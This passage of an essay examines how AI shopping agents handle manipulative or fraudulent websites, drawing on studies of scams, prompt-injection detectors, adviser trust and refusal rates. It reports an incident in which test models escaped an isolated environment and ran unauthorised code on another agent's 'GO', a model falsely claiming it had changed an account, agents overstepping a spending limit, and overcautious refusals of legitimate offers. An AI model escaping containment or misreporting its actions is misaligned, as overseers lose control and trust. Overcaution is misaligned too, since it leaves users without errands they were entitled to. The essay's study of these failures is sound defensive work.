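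**A lack of alternatives** raises R. Suppose the user must renew a licence on a government portal by midnight or pay a $500 fine. With T still at $200, the threshold is 71%, so a few dark patterns are no reason to stop. Similarly, if the only airline on a route preselects insurance and a paid seat, the agent can remove both and buy the ticket.

This reasoning applies only to the real portal. If the site is a copy, the agent can use the original instead, so it should check the web address closely first. During four weeks in October 2026, Kaur and colleagues found 152 newly certified websites impersonating government agencies.

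The user's wishes can change whether distrust is worthwhile. Someone who says "buy it from this shop, I know they're pushy" has accepted the pushiness, and the agent needn't raise it again. Another user may be happy to pay $10 more to avoid such shops.

But a user can't accept terms they haven't seen. In *ScamWorld*, agents expressed some concern in 354 of the runs in which they fell for a scam, and in 317 of these they gave the user's request as their reason for carrying on. Some agents treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. One paid 200 roubles to release a bonus of 100 roubles. Other agents said that the same kind of request did not authorise the site's terms, which is the better reading. A user who allows up to $100 for an air fryer hasn't agreed to spend what is left on a warranty.

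### Between trusting and leaving

An agent on a manipulative site has at least six options and can combine them, although the threshold makes the choice look like yes or no.

| Response | What would justify it | On the air-fryer errand |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the trick and continue | The agent can undo the trick, or the trick can't affect the result | Untick the $15 warranty and buy the fryer |
| Discount self-serving claims | The site gains if the claim is false, and the agent can't easily test it | Give little weight to the shop's own 4.8-star rating |
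| Check elsewhere | The answer could change the decision, and finding out costs less than a likely mistake | Look up the company before paying it |
| Tell or ask the user | The choice depends on the user's preferences, or the user would want to know | Report that delivery takes the total to $103 |
| Decline to pay or share data | The risk is too high for that step but not for reading the page | Note the fryer's capacity, but don't enter the card number |
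| Leave the site | Nothing the site offers is worth the remaining risk | Close a copied storefront |

The first response probably deserves more use than it gets. Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026) point out in *Before Acting, Change the State* that a correct step can have a bad result because of something the site did earlier, as when the agent checks out with a warranty that the site added to the cart. Blocking the agent at checkout keeps the user from buying the warranty, but also from buying what they wanted.

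The Veer system changes the page. Before each action, it predicts the result and compares it with the user's original request, which nothing on the website can expand. If the result would include something the user didn't ask for, Veer identifies which part of the page is responsible, what that part should look like, and what progress it must preserve. It plans the necessary clicks, makes them one at a time, checking that each had the expected effect, and then lets the agent carry on.

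The researchers compared Veer with other defences on the shopping test by Shi and colleagues, which has 315 combinations of task and deception:

| Defence | The deception worked | Task completed | Completed without being deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| VIGIL, a general safety system for agents | 9.5% | 10.2% | 5.4% |
| Veer | 0.3% | 41.0% | 41.0% |

The last column of results shows that VIGIL's users would have been better off with no defence, at least if they valued a safely completed errand more than an avoided trick. VIGIL looks successful if you read only the first column.

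The test specifies no safe way to finish once the agent has run into either of two of its seven kinds of deception, an altered link or an inflated total. The agent should then stop, tell the user, and leave the decision to them, since they may decide that a 20% overcharge is still worth paying.

An agent should also look into an airline's reputation before it starts to book. If it stops over concerns about the airline after booking the outbound flight, its user is left without a return flight. Anthropic compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline a worrying operation beforehand rather than stop halfway through.

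### Harmless text that looks like an attack

The filters that some developers use against prompt injection can also block harmless text, because plenty of it looks like an attack. An appliance manual is full of commands, and an article about web security may quote an injection to explain it.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) measured how often detectors mistake harmless prompts for attacks. The best detector trained for the study scored 0.988 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of attacks a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. It flagged only about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, but it flagged 31% of harmless prompts from public collections that touched on subjects like security or instructions to AI systems.

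Making the detector less sensitive didn't solve the problem. None of the detectors Shire and Kim trained reached an F1 of 0.95 at any setting while flagging under 10% of these prompts. Training on extra harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on similar text, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. Shire and Kim chose these prompts because they were difficult, and the prompts were messages to chatbots, so 31% isn't an estimate of how often a detector would block a shop's page.

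Even a low rate of false alarms can be a nuisance to an agent that reads a lot. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a defence with several layers flagged 5.7% of legitimate retrieved material. Most of the flagged material contained instruction-like language, as technical documentation does. If the mistakes were independent, an agent that read 20 legitimate texts on one errand would have a 69% chance of at least one false alarm.

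A defence can raise many false alarms and still miss most attacks. *PromptSleuth* (2025) tested several defences based on fixed prompt templates. On its medium-difficulty examples, they flagged nearly every harmless prompt but missed 88% to 99% of the malicious ones.

Distrust may do less harm when the model is more capable. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) examined the effects of hardening language models that identify phishing sites against prompt injections. With sufficiently capable models, the extra protection did little harm to their judgement of honest but unfamiliar sites. With weaker ones, the outcome depended on whether the model could distinguish a malicious instruction from a harmless oddity.

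The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the agent responds. An agent that discards the page loses everything on it, but one that keeps reading and only refuses to follow the page's instructions, as it should anyway, loses almost nothing.

### Honest sites that look like scams

The 47 honest sites that ReDence wrongly flagged fall into five groups. The totals here are the number of honest sites of each kind in the test:

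| Kind of site | Wrongly flagged | What looked suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Online shops | 14 of 563 (2%) | A new web address, few reviews and little history |
| Lenders | 10 of 68 (15%) | Missing details about the company |
| Prize draws | 9 of 57 (16%) | Countdowns and pushy wording |
| Home-improvement firms | 8 of 62 (13%) | Old addresses or inconsistent contact details |
| Travel sites | 6 of 64 (9%) | Bookings handled by another company |

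None of these features is dishonest. The prize draws used countdowns and pushy language for genuine promotions. The lenders were regional businesses in India, Germany, Brazil and South Africa, so an agent helping a user in one of those countries might distrust the local options more than the international ones.

Two human reviewers did no better on a smaller sample. With up to two minutes for each site, they wrongly flagged 4 of 60 honest sites and couldn't decide about another 5. They also passed 10 of 60 scam sites as honest.

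False alarms were far rarer when Kaur and colleagues ran the tool on a live stream of newly certified websites. It flagged 4,054 of 552,809 sites, and the researchers confirmed that all but 12 of these were scams. This is probably because they had picked the honest sites in the test for offering the same things that scammers claim to offer, whereas most new websites are nothing like a scam. How often an agent raises false alarms will therefore depend on its tasks. An agent that looks for loans or prize draws will probably raise many more than one that looks up restaurant menus.

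Current agents seldom abandon legitimate sites while carrying out a task. In *ScamWorld*, the six models finished between 94% and 100% of the tasks on legitimate sites. GPT-5.6 Luna fell for the fewest scams (11%) and also finished the fewest legitimate tasks (94%), but it failed only about three of 53, which is weak evidence of a trade-off. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the agents misclassified between 0% and 9% of the legitimate sites, depending on the model.

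In 817 of the 1,700 runs in which an agent correctly stopped and reported a scam, it did so before the decisive evidence was on the screen. An agent that stops on a hunch could do the same on an honest site that makes a poor first impression.

Wu and colleagues also measured the downside of making agents more careful. They added one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying or sharing details. Across the three models they tried it on, scams succeeded 24 percentage points less often, and the completion rate for legitimate tasks fell by 3 points.

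Whether the warning is worth giving depends on how many scams the agent meets. With the invented costs for the $200 payment, the warning saves an average of $48 on each scam site and loses an average of 30 cents on each honest one, so it is worth giving if more than about 1 site in 160 is a scam. If the same percentages applied to the opening hours, about a quarter of all sites would have to be unsound for the warning to be worth giving. That is a reason to include the warning when an agent is about to pay and to leave it out when the agent is only looking something up.

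### Questions that people stop reading

Asking the user looks like the safe choice whenever an agent is in doubt. It works only if the user thinks about the question.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask programmers for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do some coding, and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

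Anthropic published this to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, since they were working in a test environment. Still, the decline over the session is hard to explain except by people getting used to clicking "yes".

If users caught only 5% of bad payments, asking them about the $200 payment at a 15% risk would reduce the average loss only from $30 to $28.50. But people may well pay more attention to a bill than to a line of code. In the study by Tang and colleagues, participants almost always examined what the agent was doing when it stopped to ask them, for instance before placing an order.

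The kind of question an agent asks seems to matter too. Claude Code's users approve nearly every command, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. A plan gives them something to disagree with. Tang and colleagues warn that confirmations without evidence become "blind approvals", and suggest that an agent show what it inspected, which options it considered and what it found suspicious. Their participants were glad to let the agent fill in forms but wanted to make hard-to-reverse financial decisions themselves. One asked for the top three choices instead of a finished decision.

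An agent could usefully ask its user, "This shop charges $89, but I can't find any mention of it outside its own website. A shop I could verify charges $97. Which would you prefer?" It shouldn't interrupt them to ask the less useful question, "This site contains a countdown clock. Continue?"

### Is leaving a moral stand?

Suppose the agent finds that the fryer shop's countdown clock is fake, concludes that the shop is still sound, and leaves anyway because it disapproves of fake clocks. The user asked for an air fryer, but the agent is boycotting the shop on their behalf without their knowledge.

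Anthropic's constitution gives several grounds for objecting to this. It lists thirteen kinds of overcautious behaviour, including refusing a reasonable request because of unlikely harms, adding needless warnings, lecturing people who haven't asked for ethical guidance, judging by superficial features, overlooking alternatives to outright refusal, and checking in too often during simple tasks. Most of the thirteen concern how Claude treats a user's request, but they fit this case well. The constitution also says that being unhelpful is never "trivially safe", and that Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives, which surely include where to buy a kitchen appliance.

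The objection is stronger when many people use the same agent. One shopper who avoids a shop on principle has little effect, but if every copy of a popular agent avoids it, the shop can lose much of its trade because the company that made the agent disapproves of it. Neither the shop nor the agent's users have had a say in that decision.

On the other hand, people don't generally expect a human assistant to ignore their conscience at work. Anthropic allows Claude to decline a task as a "transparent conscientious objector". An agent that picks one shop out of hundreds can't be neutral, and many users might be pleased to learn that theirs prefers honest sellers.

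I don't think these points justify leaving the site without telling the user. A conscientious objector has to be open about objecting, and a fake countdown clock is a small wrong compared with the harms that would normally justify refusing to help someone. But the points do support choosing the shop that doesn't fake its deadlines when two offers are equally good. The agent can also mention the clock briefly and let the user decide, or follow a user's standing instruction to avoid such shops.

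None of this applies when the agent leaves a site because of the risk to the user. Refusing to send $200 to a shop that may well keep it is ordinary caution. The agent should then give the risk as its reason, without commenting on the shop's character.

### Does buying from such a site reward it?

The opposite complaint is that an agent that keeps buying from manipulative shops helps keep them in business. Each sale helps pay for the software that will rush the next visitor, and if agents never buy elsewhere, the shops have no reason to stop manipulating people.

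Anthropic's constitution lists considerations for deciding how much weight to give a possible harm, including how likely and severe it is, how many people it affects, whether it would happen anyway, and whether Claude would cause it directly. Most of these suggest that buying a single air fryer matters little. The shop chose to install its clock and will run it whether or not this agent buys, and the harm to each visitor is usually small. But the clock is there for every visitor, so the number of people affected is a reason to give the harm more weight.

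Buying from a manipulative shop also doesn't reward its tricks unless the agent falls for them. In the earlier example, the shop's clock brought in 27 extra sales, all from people who had hurried. An agent that would have bought the fryer without the clock doesn't add to that number, and if it unticks the warranty, the shop gains nothing from having ticked it. The purchase rewards the shop for selling a good fryer at a good price.

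A shop's profits all go into the same account, so a stricter critic could object to buying anything from a shop that manipulates people. But dark patterns are so common among subscription sellers that this standard would rule out most of them. A user may choose to live by such a rule, but it seems too demanding for an agent to impose on someone who needs a subscription.

Fraud is different because the user's interests align with everyone else's. A payment to a fake shop buys the user nothing and funds the next fake shop.

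An agent is most complicit when it passes the manipulation on. Suppose the shop falsely claims that only two fryers are left, and the agent tells its user, "There are only two left, so I'd buy now." The user now hears the false claim from an adviser they trust more than the shop. Anthropic says that Claude should never create false urgency against a user's interests, even if the business deploying it asks it to. An agent that repeats the claim in good faith isn't breaking that rule, but the effect on the user is much the same. It could instead say, "The shop says two are left, but I couldn't confirm that."

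## Training and testing an agent's trust in sources

An agent has to keep a shop's claims separate from its own judgement to pass them on without endorsing them. Recent experiments suggest that models often judge advice correctly when asked about it, but follow bad advice if they aren't asked.

### Bad advice from an adviser

In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six current models an adviser for three kinds of task. In the web tasks, an agent followed links between real pages to find a safe download of a video game, and some of the pages led to viruses or extortion scams. In the shopping tasks, it had to choose the best deal from four marketplace listings for the same item while avoiding scams. In the coding tasks, it chose one of four proposed changes to a program, only one of which fixed a security flaw.

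The adviser was another model, GPT-5, which had the right answer and hidden instructions either to help the agent or to mislead it. The agent knew only that the suggestion came from an external adviser. The six models' average success rates were:

| Task | No adviser | Misleading adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web (4 tasks) | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Coding (10 tasks) | 67% | 41% | 98% |
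| Shopping (10 tasks) | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Average | 71% | 31% | 91% |

Bad advice cut success rates by 40.6 percentage points on average. Models that did well alone weren't noticeably better at resisting it. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 75% of the web tasks alone and none with a misleading adviser, but it lost only 10 percentage points on the coding tasks. There were only four web tasks, so each model's figures on them are rough.

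The researchers also asked the models to rate the action the adviser wanted, from −1 (completely against the task's goal) to 1 (the best possible step). The ratings averaged −0.47 for the misleading adviser and 0.54 for the helpful one, so the models could usually tell them apart.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models trusted the adviser naively. They suspect the cause is training on people's ratings of answers, which can reward a model for agreeing with people, but they did not test this. Alternatively, the models may not have evaluated the action until someone asked them to. Either way, making an agent evaluate a suggestion before acting on it should help.

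### How the vigilance harness works

Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. One was a warning in the agent's instructions that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative, and that the agent should follow it only if it believed the recommendation was correct. The other was a program they call a vigilance harness, which sends the model three separate queries before each action:

1. Which action does the adviser recommend?
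2. How good is that action, from −1 to 1? The model sees the action but not the adviser's arguments for it.
3. What would the model do without any advice?

Keeping the queries separate means that a persuasive message can't affect the model's rating or its own choice. The harness then updates λ, its trust in the adviser, which runs from 0 to 1. If v is the model's rating of the action, the harness first calculates how well that rating fits a helpful adviser:

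g = (1 + v) / 2

The fit with a misleading adviser is 1 − g. Bayes' rule combines this with the existing trust to give P, the new probability that the adviser is helpful:

P = g × λ / (g × λ + (1 − g) × (1 − λ))

Trust then moves part of the way toward P:

λ(new) = λ + α × |v| × (P − λ)

Here α is a step size and |v| is the absolute value of the rating, so a strong rating changes trust more than a weak one. Finally, the harness compares the new trust with τ, an estimate of how often the model gets such tasks right by itself. If the trust is higher, the agent follows the adviser's recommendation; otherwise it does what it would have done alone.

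Suppose trust starts at 0.5, τ is 0.7 and α is 0.5, and the adviser recommends an action that the model rates at −0.6. Then g and P are both 0.2. Trust falls by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09, to 0.41, and the agent ignores the advice.

If the model had rated the action at +0.6, trust would have risen to 0.59, which is too low for the agent to follow the adviser. A second action with that rating would raise trust to 0.67 and a third to 0.73, so the agent would start following the adviser at the third good suggestion.

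Agents' success depends heavily on τ. When Robinson and colleagues set it to 0.2, agents with a misleading adviser succeeded in only 1% of tasks. Each shopping or coding task consists of a single decision, and under the formulas even the worst possible rating lowers trust only from 0.5 to 0.25, which is still above 0.2. The agent therefore obeys the adviser however badly it rates the advice.

With τ at 0.7, the harness can instead make the agent reject good advice. In a task with a single decision, the agent follows the adviser only if it rates the recommended action above about 0.89. Its ratings of good advice averaged 0.92 on the coding tasks but 0.65 on the shopping tasks. This probably helps explain why the harness lowered the scores of agents with a helpful adviser by 15 points on coding and 20 on shopping.

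### What the harness gains and loses

Both remedies helped against bad advice and did harm when the advice was good:

| Defence | Success with a misleading adviser | Success with a helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 91.1% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Vigilance harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |

The warning recovered 18.1 points when the advice was bad and lost 15.6 when it was good. The harness recovered 36.4 and lost 17.2.

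If every success counts equally, the harness is better than no defence only when more than about 32% of the advice is bad. Once more than about 39% is bad, an agent would do better to ignore the adviser completely, since agents with no adviser succeeded 71.2% of the time. The harness is therefore the best of the three options only between about 32% and 39%. An experiment with 24 tasks is too small to set these limits precisely, and falling for a scam is usually worse than missing the best deal, which favours caution. Still, the harness protected agents mostly by making them act as if they had no adviser.

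That is less useful on a website, where an agent can't shop without believing some of the page's claims.

A website could also exploit the single trust score. With the settings in the example, five suggestions rated at +0.6 raise trust to 0.83. If the model rates the sixth at −0.6, trust falls only to 0.75, still above the 0.7 threshold, so the agent follows advice it has just rated as bad. A shop could earn that trust with accurate claims about its price, the fryer's capacity and the delivery date, then use it to get the agent to act on a false stock notice. A harness for websites should probably keep a separate score for each kind of claim, or refuse any action that the model rates below zero.

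The harness also depends on good ratings. Robinson and colleagues tried it on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, where the models were worse at recognising bad moves, and the plain warning worked better than the harness. The harness makes the model produce more text for each action, which costs money, so the researchers suggest that the warning may be enough for lower-risk tasks.

### Ranking instructions is not enough

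Besides using harnesses and warnings, which leave the model itself unchanged, developers can train a model to treat sources differently. The best-established training of this kind teaches the model which instructions to follow. Developers give it conflicting instructions from different sources and reward it for following the one from the source with more authority. After enough examples, the model should ignore an instruction on a web page to forward the user's email.

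This training should help in cases like one that Robinson and colleagues describe. In July 2026, during a security test, some of OpenAI's internal models broke out of an isolated environment and coordinated through a makeshift message board. One agent had reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" and set an artificial six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran unauthorised code. A model that had properly learned to rank instructions would not have done so, because another agent on a message board couldn't authorise anything.

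The same training wouldn't help with a scam listing for a second-hand laptop. The listing gives no orders, so the model has no conflict to resolve. It has to decide whether the seller has the laptop, and it can't work that out by ranking sources by authority.

Training a model to ignore injected instructions could teach it to distrust web text in general if web pages are always the source of the attack in the training examples. A developer could check for this by including pages that contain both an injected command and a correct fact the user needs. The model should earn the full reward only if it ignores the command and uses the fact.

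### Teaching a model when to change its mind

The same problem arises in training models to resist persuasion. If every persuasive message in the training examples is wrong, a model can get a perfect score by never changing its answer. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2025), Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal therefore trained models to accept good persuasion and resist bad persuasion.

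For a shopping agent, such examples might come in pairs. In one, the agent plans to buy a fryer and reads a page that correctly says the fryer is too small for the user's family. In the other, the page makes the same claim about a fryer that is large enough. The pages are worded alike, so the model can do well on both only by comparing the claim with the fryer's capacity.

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) criticise studies of this kind for often reporting the rate at which a model resists bad persuasion and the rate at which it accepts good persuasion without combining them. A model that simply becomes more stubborn resists both more often, and readers may not be able to tell whether it has learned to distinguish them. They also cite evidence that when models reason step by step or reflect on their answers, they resist bad corrections only by resisting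 valid ones too.

### Rewarding the right outcome

A developer could reward the final result instead of labelling each message as good or bad. On the air-fryer errand, the agent would earn its reward if it got the user a suitable fryer for under $100 without buying a warranty or giving away any data. An agent would score badly if it left every manipulative shop or believed every stock notice.

The training reward has to depend on more than finishing the task. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a purchase at an inflated price still counted as complete under the usual measure, so training on that measure would reward the agent even when it overpays. The marketplaces Li and colleagues built would be more suitable, because each task has one best product and each marketplace has a neutral and a steering version.

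Outcome rewards have three weaknesses:

- **Lucky guesses earn the full reward.** An agent that believes a false stock notice but happens to buy the right fryer gets the same score as one that saw through the notice. It may then repeat the false notice to a user.
- **Some outcomes take too long.** Whether a real shop delivers, or refunds a faulty fryer, may not be clear for weeks. Developers will mostly have to train on simulated shops, where they decide who is honest.
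- **The agent learns how common bad sites are in training.** Suppose a dark pattern is 1.6 times as common on unreliable sites as on reliable ones, as in an earlier example. If half of the training sites are unreliable, a site with a dark pattern has a 62% chance of being unreliable. If a tenth of real sites are unreliable, the chance is 15%. An agent that learned its caution from the training sites would be much too suspicious of real ones.

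Developers could reduce the last problem by varying the share of unreliable sites, or by having the agent state its risk estimate separately from its decision. They could then correct the estimate for the sites the agent will actually visit.

### When the model learns to fear pop-ups

A model learns whatever distinguishes the rewarded answers from the others, which may not be what its developers intended. If every untrustworthy shop in the training set has a pop-up and a countdown clock, and every trustworthy shop has neither, the model can get a perfect score by avoiding pop-ups, without learning anything about false prices or fake reviews. On the real web, it would abandon trustworthy shops with newsletter pop-ups and trust scams that have no pop-ups.

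Testing the model on more shops of the same kind wouldn't expose the problem, because the shortcut would work there too. Asking the model for its reasons might not help either, because Wan and colleagues found a mismatch between what models rated as convincing and what swayed them.

Developers should break the connection between pop-ups and unsound shops in the training data by giving some sound shops pop-ups and making some unsound ones look plain, so that a pop-up doesn't help predict which shops are sound. They could also make two copies of a shop that differ only in whether the fryer's stated capacity is true, and two more that differ only in whether there is a clock.

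The evidence that manipulative shops are less reliable is weak. If they are somewhat less reliable, training the model to make no connection between manipulation and unreliability would go slightly too far, but adding a small, measured connection later would be easier than removing an exaggerated one that the model had learned by accident.

### What published instructions tell models

Developers can also guide a model through its system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation. Published system prompts contain little about how much to trust a website.

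Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), in the version of 9 November, contains a rule for when someone asks how much of an over-the-counter medicine to give a child. Claude should search for the product's label and confirm it against an official copy, such as the one on DailyMed, a US government website. If it can't find the label, it shouldn't give a number from memory. The rule is sensible because a small error could do real harm and a good independent source exists.

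For most other subjects, Anthropic has Claude recommend or use web search for recent facts, without explaining how to weigh what it finds. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) does the same, but also requires Claude to say when it can't verify a web address, name or figure.

Anthropic may give fuller guidance elsewhere. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published prompt and got the reply that Anthropic adds instructions depending on which features are switched on, including guidelines on web search and citations. A model's description of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one would explain why the published text is so thin. On a help page, Anthropic also tells users to review the sources Claude cites, which leaves part of the checking to them.

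In 2025, xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, published broader rules about sources. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that one rule required Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. According to The Decoder, Grok 4's prompt also required it to look for sources representing all sides of a contentious topic. The rule about bias covers only opinions, but it applies to every outlet, so it can't help Grok tell a careful newspaper from a careless one.

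A third rule, quoted in Willison (2025), was limited to one subject. It stated that outside sources "cannot be trusted" about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences. A developer knows some things about its model that the web gets wrong. But outsiders often discover how a model misbehaves, so the rule could also keep Grok from learning about its faults.

### A two-by-two test

None of these methods is much use unless developers can tell whether it worked. A good test would vary two things independently: whether the site manipulates its visitors and whether its offer is sound. On the air-fryer errand, that gives four versions of the shop:

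| | Sound offer | Unsound offer |
|---|---|---|
| **Manipulative site** | The clock is fake, but the $89 fryer is as described. The agent should buy it without the warranty. | The clock is fake, and the fryer holds 3 litres instead of the stated 5. The agent should look elsewhere. |
| **Plain site** | There is no clock, and the fryer is as described. The agent should buy it. | There is no clock, but the stated capacity is false. The agent should look elsewhere. |

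The agent needs some way to discover that a stated capacity is false, such as the manufacturer's manual on another site, because otherwise the test would only measure luck. The four pages should also be identical apart from the clock and the fryer's real capacity.

Many tests count only how often a trick succeeds, so an agent that refuses every offer gets a perfect score. Basta and colleagues make the same point about tests in which customers pressure an AI agent to break company policy, so they also counted how often agents wrongly refused legitimate customers.

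Take two agents with these invented refusal rates:

| Version of the shop | Agent A refuses | Agent B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative, unsound | 99% | 80% |
| Manipulative, sound | 75% | 5% |
| Plain, unsound | 81% | 80% |
| Plain, sound | 5% | 5% |

On a test with only manipulative, unsound shops, Agent A looks nearly perfect and clearly better than Agent B. But the other rows show that Agent A also turns down three quarters of the good offers on manipulative sites. On plain sites, the two agents perform almost the same. Agent A is reacting mostly to the clock, while Agent B ignores it and checks the fryer.

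### Measuring discrimination with d-prime

If the four versions are equally common, Agent A refuses 90% of unsound offers and 40% of sound ones, while Agent B refuses 80% and 5%. Researchers can compare the agents using signal detection theory, which separately measures how well an agent distinguishes sound offers from unsound ones and how readily it refuses offers in general.

The theory assumes that each offer produces some level of suspicion in the agent, and that the agent refuses when the suspicion passes a threshold. Unsound offers produce more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

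d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of unsound offers the agent refuses, and F is the share of sound offers it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

| Agent | z(H) | z(F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (refuses 90% and 40%) | 1.28 | −0.25 | 1.5 |
| B (refuses 80% and 5%) | 0.84 | −1.64 | 2.5 |

Agent B is much better at telling sound offers from unsound ones. An agent that refused everything would have a d′ of 0, because it would treat both groups the same way. (The function z is infinite at 100%, so researchers adjust such rates slightly before using the formula.)

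The agent's readiness to refuse is its bias, c:

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

A negative c means the agent refuses readily, and a positive c means it is reluctant to refuse. Agent A's c is about −0.5, and Agent B's is about 0.4.

A higher d′ doesn't guarantee a lower cost to the user. With the earlier costs for the $200 payment, Agent A would be cheaper if more than about 15% of offers were unsound, because it misses fewer of them. But if Agent B became more cautious, lowering its threshold until it also caught 90% of unsound offers, it would refuse only about 11% of sound ones, compared with Agent A's 40%. A developer can adjust a threshold fairly easily, for instance with a warning. Improving d′ is harder because the agent has to get better at recognising unsound offers.

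Calculating d′ separately for manipulative and plain sites reveals the clock's effect, which a single score for all four versions would hide. Agent A's d′ is about 2.5 on plain sites and 1.7 on manipulative ones, and its bias falls from 0.4 to −1.5. The clock therefore makes the agent a little worse at judging offers and much more inclined to refuse them.

### Correction or manipulation?

Basta and colleagues used these measures to test seven models, though the pressure came from users, not websites. They first found questions that each model consistently got right or consistently got wrong. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer to the questions the model had gotten right, and for the correct answer to the others. A good model would change its answer only when the user was right.

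| Model | Gave in to a user who was wrong |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | At most 25% |
| Ministral 3 (three sizes) | 53% to 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% to 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% to 100% |

Only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well, with a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8 across different kinds of pressure, such as plain disagreement, claims of expertise and repetition. The Ministral and DeepSeek models stayed below 0.9. Llama gave in so often, whoever was right, that the researchers couldn't estimate its d′ reliably.

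One form of pressure was to name a textbook that supposedly supported the user's answer. The models could not look it up. Compared with plain disagreement, these citations made five of the seven models more likely to give in and four of them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. More forceful wording added little, and it made the GPT-6 models slightly less likely to give in. If the same holds for websites, an unsupported "experts recommend" may sway an agent more than forceful wording does.

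The experiment has a flaw similar to the pop-up problem. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, so a model could have worked out whether the user was right by recognising the real titles. The results may therefore overstate how well models judge citations they don't recognise.

Basta and colleagues also tried instructing models to change an answer only if the argument for changing it held up when they re-examined it. When users claimed expertise, this cut how often Llama gave in to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also cut how often Llama accepted valid corrections from 99% to 38%. For GPT-6 Luna, the instruction reduced both rates without improving d′. Like the warning that Robinson and colleagues tested, the instruction mainly made models less likely to change their answers, whether the user was right or wrong.

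In a separate experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents that could change an account's email address only after the system had verified the customer. Five of the seven never made the change without verification, even though some of them had readily abandoned correct answers under pressure. A clear rule and a trustworthy signal from the system seem to have been enough for those five. Ministral 3B broke the rule in 36% of the conversations in which an unverified customer claimed authority. Ministral 8B rarely broke it, but refused half of the verified customers and told another fifth that it had made the change when it hadn't.

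A test of trust therefore has to measure an agent's actions as well as its opinions. The models in Robinson and colleagues' experiment rated advice correctly but followed it anyway, while several models here gave in during an argument but kept to the policy when they had to act.

### Too little trust in teachers

An agent can also be too suspicious of someone who is trying to help. In *Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), models played a student translating a difficult sentence. A teacher either corrected the translation on purpose or accidentally revealed their own attempt. The models' judgments shifted less after the deliberate correction. For example, when the teacher and student shared a goal and GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its average shift was 0.42 after a correction and 0.65 after an accidental glimpse.

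Chen and colleagues count this as good vigilance, since a deliberate message could be an attempt to influence the student. They also designed a prompt that widened the gap, to 0.38 and 0.71, which they consider an improvement.

Resisting the correction could just as well be excessive scepticism. A teacher who shares the student's goal has no reason to mislead, so a deliberate correction should usually get at least as much weight as an overheard attempt. The paper gives the accuracy of the models' first guesses but not of their translations after they heard from the teacher, so we cannot tell whether resisting the correction helped. An agent would make an equivalent mistake if it discounted a manufacturer's safety instructions because the manufacturer wrote them to influence readers.

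The evidence is weak because the models are old and some of the figures may not be new measurements. The paper's correlations for seven of these models on a language-tutoring task match, to two decimal places, the ones that Wu, Liu and colleagues reported for stories about credit cards, houses and medicine.

### Making the test hard to game

The two-by-two test measures whether an agent deals with the right shops. A developer could separately test whether it believes the right claims by having it give a probability for each claim on a page. If its trust is calibrated, about 80% of the claims it rates as 80% likely should be true. The developer should check calibration separately for prices, stock notices and reviews, because an agent that believes prices too little and reviews too much could look well calibrated on average.

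The test sites should also include kinds of manipulation that the agent never saw in training. An agent that has learned to check capacities and totals should handle a new trick about as well as a familiar one, while an agent that has memorised what countdown clocks look like will probably do much worse.

Developers already measure how often a model complies with harmful requests from users and how often it refuses legitimate ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests on some coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones. For Claude Opus 5, the company reported safe responses to harmful requests and one of the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal among recent models. A developer could similarly publish how often an agent trusts manipulative websites and how often it distrusts honest ones.

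The test would need many legitimate sites, because a good agent should seldom refuse them. To distinguish an agent that refuses 5% of legitimate offers from one that refuses 10%, the test would need roughly 430 such offers for each agent, by the usual statistical standards. ScamWorld, with 53 legitimate sites, was large enough to show that agents fall for scams, but too small to show reliably which agents were slightly too suspicious.
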